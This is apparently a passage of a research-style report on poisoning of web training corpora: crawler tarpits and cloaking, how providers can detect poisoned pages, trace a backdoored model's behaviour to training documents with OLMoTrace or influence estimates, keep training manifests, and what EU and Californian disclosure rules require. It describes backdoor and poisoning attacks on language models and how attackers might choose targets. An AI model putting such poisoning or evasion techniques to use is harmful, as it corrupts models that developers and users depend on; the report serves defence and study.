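Crawler tarpits serve nonsense mainly to keep crawlers occupied. Nepenthes, released in January 2025, serves its maze of pages slowly. Iocaine responds with text that takes little computing power to generate, so that a crawler uses less of the real site's capacity. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth leads crawlers into AI-generated pages. Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, a Russian explainer, says that the Associated Press and Condé Nast use AI Labyrinth, and that misleading a crawler is less likely to alert its operator than blocking it.

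The mazes do keep crawlers requesting pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested its own crawler on an Iocaine site and a matched site of real text. The crawler finished the real site after 395 requests, but on the Iocaine site it reached the study's limit of 1,500 requests with 5,053 URLs still queued.

Owners have practical reasons for using such tools. In April 2026 the server behind vulpinecitrus.info received about 50 requests a second for more than a day. Owners also get few readers in return. According to Cloudflare figures from mid-2025 in *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent to a site. The figure was 1,700 for OpenAI's crawler and 73,000 for Anthropic's.

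To a site owner, a decoy harms only uninvited visitors, and some tools warn crawlers away. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for web forums, hides its links from readers and by default uses robots.txt to tell crawlers to avoid the poisoned pages, so crawlers that obey the file never see them. But the public Nepenthes maze is also open to crawlers that obey robots.txt, and Common Crawl has archived hundreds of its pages.

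A maze built to waste a crawler's time contaminates a corpus in the same way as data poisoning, although it is not strictly poisoning because its purpose is not to change a model. A provider has to remove the nonsense whatever the site owner intended. Between 0% and 6.7% of the Nepenthes and Iocaine pages passed the three text pipelines, but 69% of the pages from a blogger's homemade maze passed FineWeb's. *Anti-AI in the Wild* also searched two of the crawls behind the published FineWeb corpus, which included 36 captures of the Nepenthes maze, and found one of those pages in FineWeb.

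Some decoy sites don't use cloaking. *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) describes a website for an invented company that served a billion requests in five months. Its archive pages are generated on request, but each web address always returns the same text to both people and crawlers, so visiting the site in a browser or comparing captures over time would not reveal anything odd.

### Comparing two fetches of the same page

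To detect cloaking, a provider can fetch a page with its crawler, fetch it again with an ordinary browser from an unrelated IP address, and compare the text. A commenter in atomic128's thread thought this would be trivial for a large laboratory, which could compare the pages a newspaper serves its crawler with those one paying subscriber sees.

Pages can also differ for harmless reasons, so comparing two fetches is not enough to show that a site is deceiving crawlers. Nagel confirmed that a crawler may see different content from another location or through a proxy. A site may choose a language based on the visitor's IP address, adapt the page to a returning reader, or publish a new story between the two visits. Automation also changes the result. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) cites a study in which a crawler revisited pages that 30 people had browsed. The crawler missed 45% of the sites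 where those people had encountered fingerprinting, a method of tracking visitors.

Repeating each fetch separates some of these causes. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) used repeat visits to find which news sites refuse AI crawlers. The researchers visited each site normally, then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, then normally again, and discarded any site whose two normal responses differed. A provider could alternate two crawler fetches with two browser fetches and measure how much the texts overlap in five-word sequences, as Waight and colleagues did. The values below are invented; 1 means identical text and 0 means no overlap.

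| Page | Crawler and crawler | Browser and browser | Crawler and browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary article | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| News front page | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Site in English for Americans, French for others | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Site with one fixed poisoned page for crawlers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Site that relays Poison Fountain to crawlers | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The front page is not suspicious, because it changes for everyone. The relay stands out because only the crawler's text keeps changing. The bilingual site and the fixed poisoned page produce the same pattern, so the provider needs to fetch each page again with a browser in the crawler's region to tell them apart. The bilingual site would then return its English page, while the poisoner's site would still return the harmless one.

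Checking one page on each of the 37.1 million domains in Common Crawl's February 2026 archive would take three extra fetches per domain, or 111 million. That is under 6% of a monthly crawl and seems practical. But if 1% of honest domains failed the test, someone would have to investigate 371,000 of them. Checking one page per domain can also miss sites that cloak only some of their pages. If a site cloaks a share p of its pages, a check of n random pages finds at least one cloaked page with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If it cloaks 1% of its pages, the provider must check about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one.

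The test fails if the site also recognises the second visitor as a crawler, because it would then serve the same poisoned page both times and the provider would wrongly conclude that the page was clean. Zychlinski notes that sites can check whether a visitor's address belongs to a data centre, and Iocaine checks for programs that pretend to be browsers.

Outsiders can copy a crawler's name but not its IP address, so a site that verifies addresses will treat them as impostors. This limits the news study and a tool mentioned in *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which fetches a shop's pages under several AI crawlers' names and compares each with a browser's copy. Only the provider can test what its own crawler receives. A team that works from Common Crawl's archive cannot run this test either, and the page may have changed by the time the team downloads the archive.

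### Whether a crawler should publish its addresses

When a provider publishes its crawler's name and addresses, site owners can refuse it, complain about it and detect impostors, but a poisoner can also recognize it and serve it different pages. *Get In, Decide, Prove* mentions a proposal to sign requests cryptographically. Signatures would make impersonation harder, but they would also let a site that cloaks identify the crawler even more reliably.

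Many sites also block crawlers that identify themselves. *Towards an Agent-First Web* reports that between July 2025 and January 2026, nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked search crawlers such as Googlebot. *Is Misinformation More Open?* found that 16.9% of reputable news sites actively blocked both of Anthropic's crawler names, compared with 9.8% of misinformation sites, so a crawler that identifies itself may collect a worse selection of news.

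A crawler that hides its identity avoids both problems but harms the sites. Silvers recorded 248 million requests from a crawler that he attributes to Alibaba's Qwen. The requests identified the browser as Chrome and listed Google as the referring site. The crawler read robots.txt 91 times, while Anthropic's ClaudeBot read it about 245,000 times and made a quarter as many requests. A low count can mislead, since OpenAI's GPTBot read the file only five times but may share results with another OpenAI crawler that read it 195,000 times. In a post cited by *terms.txt* (2026), Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of using undeclared crawlers to get around sites' refusals. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that AI-related scrapers route their traffic through household connections, some of them on hacked devices.

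In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), researchers served visiting crawlers unique marker strings and then looked for those strings in chatbots' answers. This is a harmless use of much the same technique as cloaking. Some chatbots got their text through crawlers with declared names, and others through visitors with generic names. A site owner who blocks every known AI crawler may therefore still supply text to a chatbot. If the chatbot gets its text from a search engine, the owner may have to leave that search engine's index to prevent this.

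A provider could collect its corpus with a declared crawler and use undeclared addresses only to fetch a small sample of pages for comparison. It could fetch only pages that the site already allows the declared crawler to visit, keep the second copies out of training, and publish the addresses after retiring them so that owners could check their logs. Until then, owners would have to trust the provider, and many have little reason to. But a few visits to pages already open to the crawler are a much smaller breach than collecting a whole corpus from undeclared addresses, and without them the provider cannot tell whether a site is showing its crawler a different version of a page.

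## How precisely a source must be identified for each response

Once a provider has decided that a document is poisoned, it can delete it without knowing which server delivered the page or who runs that server. Most other responses also require less than a host's identity. The table lists the minimum a provider must know for each response.

| Response | Least information needed | Server address | Name of a person or organisation |
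|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a document | Its position in the corpus | No | No |
| Remove all copies | The text, or enough of it to match | No | No |
| Stop crawling a domain | The domain, and the date of any change of owner | No | No |
| Find related sites | Several unusual features that the sites share | Often useful | No |
| Warn the owner of an abused site | The URL, the passage and a way to reach the owner | No | No |
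| Report a site to its hosting company | The URL, the server address and the time of the fetch | Yes | Only the hosting company's |
| Seek sanctions or prosecution | Who acted, what they did and evidence that they meant to | As evidence | Yes |

### Where more information might help

Deleting pages does not stop an operator with hundreds of domains from returning in the next crawl. This is a good reason to look for related sites, but not to find out who owns them.

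A provider can remove reprints using the text alone, but to remove translations too, such as those on the Pravda sites, it will usually need the domains.

A provider warning the owner of an abused site needs to give them the planted text and the approximate date it appeared. If a planted comment is missing from the March capture of the page but present in April's, the owner knows which weeks of logs to check. The warning should go out quickly because many sites delete their logs after a few months.

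A provider might also want the contributor IP addresses logged by the owners of several abused sites, to check whether one person posted on all of them. It would learn little if the attacker used a proxy service with thousands of household connections. It would also then hold contributor data that its crawler never receives.

A hosting company can act on a server address, a URL and a date, because it knows which customer had that address at the time. If the address belongs to a CDN, the provider has to ask the CDN to act or to forward the complaint. The hosting company may see no reason to act, since a false article about phosphate probably breaks no law. The provider's corpus is clean whether or not the company acts, so the provider needs to report the site only if it wants the site taken offline.

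Sanctions and criminal charges are aimed at particular people or organisations. They require proof of who acted and usually of what they intended.

### A propaganda network in the corpus

Suppose that a provider learns from the news that its corpus contains pages from the Pravda network. It can do a lot with web addresses alone, as DFRLab did in its audit of Common Crawl. The group could check a large sample of the network's articles because CheckFirst maintains a public dashboard of them. A provider could proceed as follows:

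1. Search the corpus for the 193 domains that VIGINUM published and for later ones such as news-pravda.com.
2. Read a sample of the pages, delete those it objects to, and stop crawling the domains.
3. Use the deleted text as a reference collection and look for copies on other domains.
4. Work out which earlier versions of the corpus contain the pages, and tell the developers who used them.

Many matches in the third step will be the originals from which the network copied its articles. The provider then has to decide whether it objects to the text itself or only to the network's repetition of it.

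If the corpus has no web addresses, the provider can skip straight to text matching, but it must get the reference articles from somewhere else, such as the dashboard.

Server addresses would add little for the 193 domains, because VIGINUM has already traced them and anyone can use its list. They would help find domains that nobody has listed yet, like the 21 that DFRLab found at one of the published addresses in August 2024. This suggests that a few investigators could trace servers and publish the domains they find, while most providers kept no server data. Providers would then depend on the investigators to keep the lists accurate and up to date.

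An authority with legal powers could get records that a provider cannot. The hosting company Reg.ru should know who paid for the servers, and Google should know who received the money from the advertising code that TigerWeb's website shared with fourteen news sites. A court could order Google to hand over those details, but Reg.ru, a Russian company, seems unlikely to answer a French court. The records might show whether TigerWeb had a client, which would matter a great deal for sanctions but would not change which pages the provider deletes.

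These measures clean the data for the next model but don't change models that developers have already trained. DFRLab points out that a chatbot that searches the web can exclude a bad domain when it answers, but poisoned training data is harder to fix. Retraining without the poisoned documents is the only remedy that clearly removes their influence, and the developer has to know which documents to leave out. But in experiments by Souly and colleagues, further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor, and fine-tuning removed most of the company preference that Graf and colleagues had planted in their larger models. DFRLab's claim that a full and very expensive retrain is the only fix is therefore probably too strong.

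### Matching a model's answer to its training text

Sometimes the developer starts with a model that misbehaves and doesn't know which documents caused the behavior. The simplest approach is to search the training data for phrases from the model's output.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this in a few seconds. They built it at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the complete training data of its OLMo models. For the OLMo 2 model with 32 billion parameters, this comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works in four steps:

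1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and that would no longer match if it were any longer. Stretches cannot run on past the end of a sentence or line.
2. It keeps the rarest stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by BM25, a standard search score that rewards shared words, especially uncommon ones.

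The tool measures the rarity of a stretch by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens:

p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ),

where p(t) is token t's share of the training data. Five tokens that each make up a thousandth of the data give 10^-15. Four tokens that each make up a hundred-thousandth give 10^-20, so the tool would prefer this shorter stretch of rarer words.

The search is fast because the team built an index in advance that lists every position in the corpus, in alphabetical order of the text that begins there. If the whole corpus were "roots take up phosphate", the index would list "phosphate", "roots take up phosphate", "take up phosphate" and "up phosphate". Suppose a model writes "take up nitrate". The tool finds that this phrase would belong just before "take up phosphate". The longest match is always with one of the two neighbouring entries, in this case "take up". Each comparison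 rules out half of the remaining list, so about 42 comparisons are enough to search 4.6 trillion positions.

In a test on 98 conversations, the answers averaged 458 tokens and the search took an average of 4.46 seconds. A human expert rated each document's relevance to the conversation from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43, so many of the results were only loosely related. The team later adjusted the settings using GPT-4o as the judge, and raised GPT-4o's average rating for the top five from 1.28 to 1.50.

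Liu and colleagues warn that a document matching a model's answer did not necessarily cause it. A common phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and the model could have learned it from any of them or put it together itself.

The tool should still be useful against some kinds of poison. If a model issued the command that Hu and colleagues planted, the web address in the command would lead to the planted documents. The tool would show only ten of them, but an investigator could use the same index to list the rest. The tool would do much worse on the gibberish backdoor, because a model that produces random tokens will rarely repeat a long sequence from its training data. An investigator who knew the trigger could search for that instead. The tool could not find the poison made by Bouaziz and colleagues, because that poison never contains the words it teaches.

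Exact matching also fails when wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. The study scored each method by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/r, where r is the true source's position in the results. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored between 29.7 and 45.3 percentage points below a competing method, because each changed name breaks a long match into short ones that many documents share. It did better on passages of seven tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. These tests were preliminary, and the study left OLMoTrace out of its main comparison.

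### Estimating which documents influenced an answer

An influence estimate gets closer to the question of cause. It approximates how a model would have changed if a particular document had been missing from its training data. Let L(a) be the model's loss on an answer a, which is higher when the model finds the answer less likely. In the classical method, removing document z from a training set of n documents changes this loss by about

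(1/n) ∇L(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L(a) and ∇L(z) are the gradients for the answer and the document, and H is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves around the finished model. A large positive value means that the answer would have been much less likely without the document.

Because the method compares gradients, it could in principle find the indirect poison made by Bouaziz and colleagues, which text matching misses.

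Influence functions are hard to compute for large models. For a model with 13 billion parameters, H would have about 1.7 × 10^20 entries, so practical methods have to approximate it. They also need a gradient for every document, which takes roughly as much computation as training the model again. Liu and colleagues call influence functions intractable for training data of trillions of tokens. A developer could instead use text matching or a list of suspicious domains to pick out a few thousand candidate documents, and estimate the influence of only those. That would work only if the poisoned documents were among the candidates.

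*TRAK* (2023) presents one of the approximate methods and applies it to fact tracing, which means finding the training examples that led a language model to output a fact. In its benchmark, researchers fine-tune a model on a set of abstracts and note which questions it answers correctly only after fine-tuning. A tracing method must then find the abstracts that express those facts. This is much easier than a real investigation because the fine-tuning set is tiny compared with a web corpus. The benchmark also counts a document as correct if the document expresses the fact, so a method could score well and still miss poisoned documents that don't state what the model learns from them.

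*Poison Forensics* (Shan and colleagues, 2022) is an earlier method designed specifically for poisoning. An investigator starts with one example of the model's misbehaviour, groups the training data by its effect on the model, and makes the model unlearn one group at a time. If the misbehaviour persists without a group, that group is probably clean and the investigator sets it aside. Repeating this narrows down the data that could be responsible. The researchers reported recovering nearly all of the poisoned data in six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers. These models and their training sets were far smaller than those of a current language model, for which even one round of unlearning could take a lot of computation. *UTrace* (2024) addresses the same problem for models that several parties train together.

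### Keeping a list of what each model was trained on

To search, rank or unlearn documents, a developer must still be able to identify them. These methods therefore depend on a training manifest, a list of the documents that went into each version of a model.

Without a manifest of the training data, outsiders can only guess whether a model was trained on a particular document. DFRLab had to guess when Llama 3.1 did not reproduce the Doppelgänger articles. Meta could look up whether it had trained on them if it kept a manifest.

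A useful manifest would hold a hash of each document's final text, its web address, the position of its crawl record, the stage of training, and how many times the model was trained on it. A hash takes 32 bytes, and the other details might take another 70. For the 3.2 billion documents used to train OLMo 2, the manifest would take about 320 gigabytes. The text itself would take about 18 terabytes at four characters per token, and OLMoTrace runs on a machine with 40 terabytes of disk.

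A developer who works from Common Crawl may not need a second copy of all the text, because the manifest leads back to the archive. However, the archive does not contain the developer's rephrased versions of pages, so the developer must keep those too. The manifest does not need a column for server addresses, because an investigator with a good reason to look one up can find it in the crawl record.

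The manifest also helps when the investigation begins with a document. If a researcher reports 250 poisoned pages, the developer can look up their web addresses and hashes in it to find out which models were trained on them. This shows only that the pages were in the data, so the developer must still test whether they had any effect.

### What the law requires developers to publish

Recent disclosure laws require much less detail than this. The EU's AI Act requires every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content, in the form set out in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems available to the public in the state. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes a court that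 described the California law as requiring a "high-level summary" of the datasets that addresses twelve listed topics.

| Rule | Domains the developer must list | Ready-made datasets | Individual documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, larger developers | The top 10% by amount of content scraped | Names of the large ones | No |
| EU, small and medium-sized firms | The top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer | Names of the large ones | No |
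| California | None | Sources or owners, among other topics | No |

In the EU template, a public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind that the developer used. The rule for listing scraped domains depends on the size of the company. If each scraped as many domains as Common Crawl did in February 2026, a large company would have to list 3.7 million of them and a small firm 1,000. A small firm reaches that 1,000-domain limit once it has scraped 20,000 domains.

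The template has a large gap for poisoning. Its domain list covers only pages that the developer crawled or had crawled on its behalf. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that trained only on Common Crawl would name it but list no domains. Yet Common Crawl supplies nearly all the documents in the open corpora that Graf and colleagues examined.

Ranking domains by size also favours the wrong sites for this purpose. A propaganda site with 40,000 pages might well be in a large company's top 10%, but probably not in a small firm's list. If an attacker placed one or two documents on each of 200 small sites, those sites would appear on neither list.

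These gaps are understandable, because the Commission did not design the template to detect poison. Its notice mentions copyright, data protection, consumer rights, discrimination, research and competition, and balances them against trade secrets. The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* criticises the template for giving writers too little information. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from a particular domain, but this is voluntary. The Commission promised in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) to explore further ways for rightsholders to get such information.

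### Compliance in 2026

The EU duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year, and most large developers published nothing at first. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026 and graded them against 242 criteria. Their *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) reports that four passed and that the Swiss model Apertus got the best marks. The fifth, for Microsoft's Phi, failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any summaries at that point.

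The number of public summaries rose as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 in early August. On the lab's scale, most got about a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. These grades are the judgements of a research group that wants more disclosure, but two of its findings are easy to check. No developer had listed the websites it crawled, and most of those that used Common Crawl did not say which version.

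The second omission matters because Common Crawl publishes a searchable index for each crawl. Anyone who knew which versions the developer used could check whether a poisoned page might have reached the developer. Without that information, an outsider can say only that the page is in an archive the developer partly used.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission sent requests about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor joined informal talks. Other requests concerned safety and security. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*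 (2026) had already reported them on 26 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes them as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

California's law has no enforcement provision. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that the state's attorney general can enforce it through a general law on unfair competition. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted disclosures. xAI sued, arguing among other things that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had described its secrets only in general terms. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's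 *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

### Whether published source lists help attackers

A public list of sources could also help an attacker choose targets. Graf and colleagues note that earlier attacks exploited known data sources. Carlini and colleagues could find expired domains to buy only because the makers of the image datasets had published every web address. Someone with a developer's domain list could look for domains about to expire or sites that let strangers post comments.

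The additional risk is small for a developer that relies on Common Crawl, because Common Crawl's index already shows which domains it collects. The risk is greater for a company with its own crawler and private filters. The EU list covers domains whose content the company used for training, so it would show an attacker which sites had passed the filters.

However, the list covers only sites the company has already crawled. An attacker who buys a listed domain cannot change the company's stored copy, and benefits only if the company crawls the site again. By then, a company that tracks changes of ownership could treat the domain as new. Attackers can also do without a list, since the comment attack works on pages chosen at random.

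The risk of publishing sources grows with the level of detail. A list of domains gives an attacker some general guidance, but a public manifest would show which pages passed the filters and which similar pages did not, so an attacker could work out what the filters let through. The Allen Institute accepts this risk so that others can study its models. A commercial developer could keep the manifest private, let auditors search it, and publish only the domain list and the versions of Common Crawl it used.

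The same developer could answer questions about individual domains, as the Commission recommends. It would have to check who was asking, because an attacker could otherwise query one domain after another until the answers revealed most of the list. It could require site owners to prove control of a domain, for example by adding a code to its DNS records. Researchers who find poisoned content on someone else's site could not pass that check, so they would need a separate way to report it.
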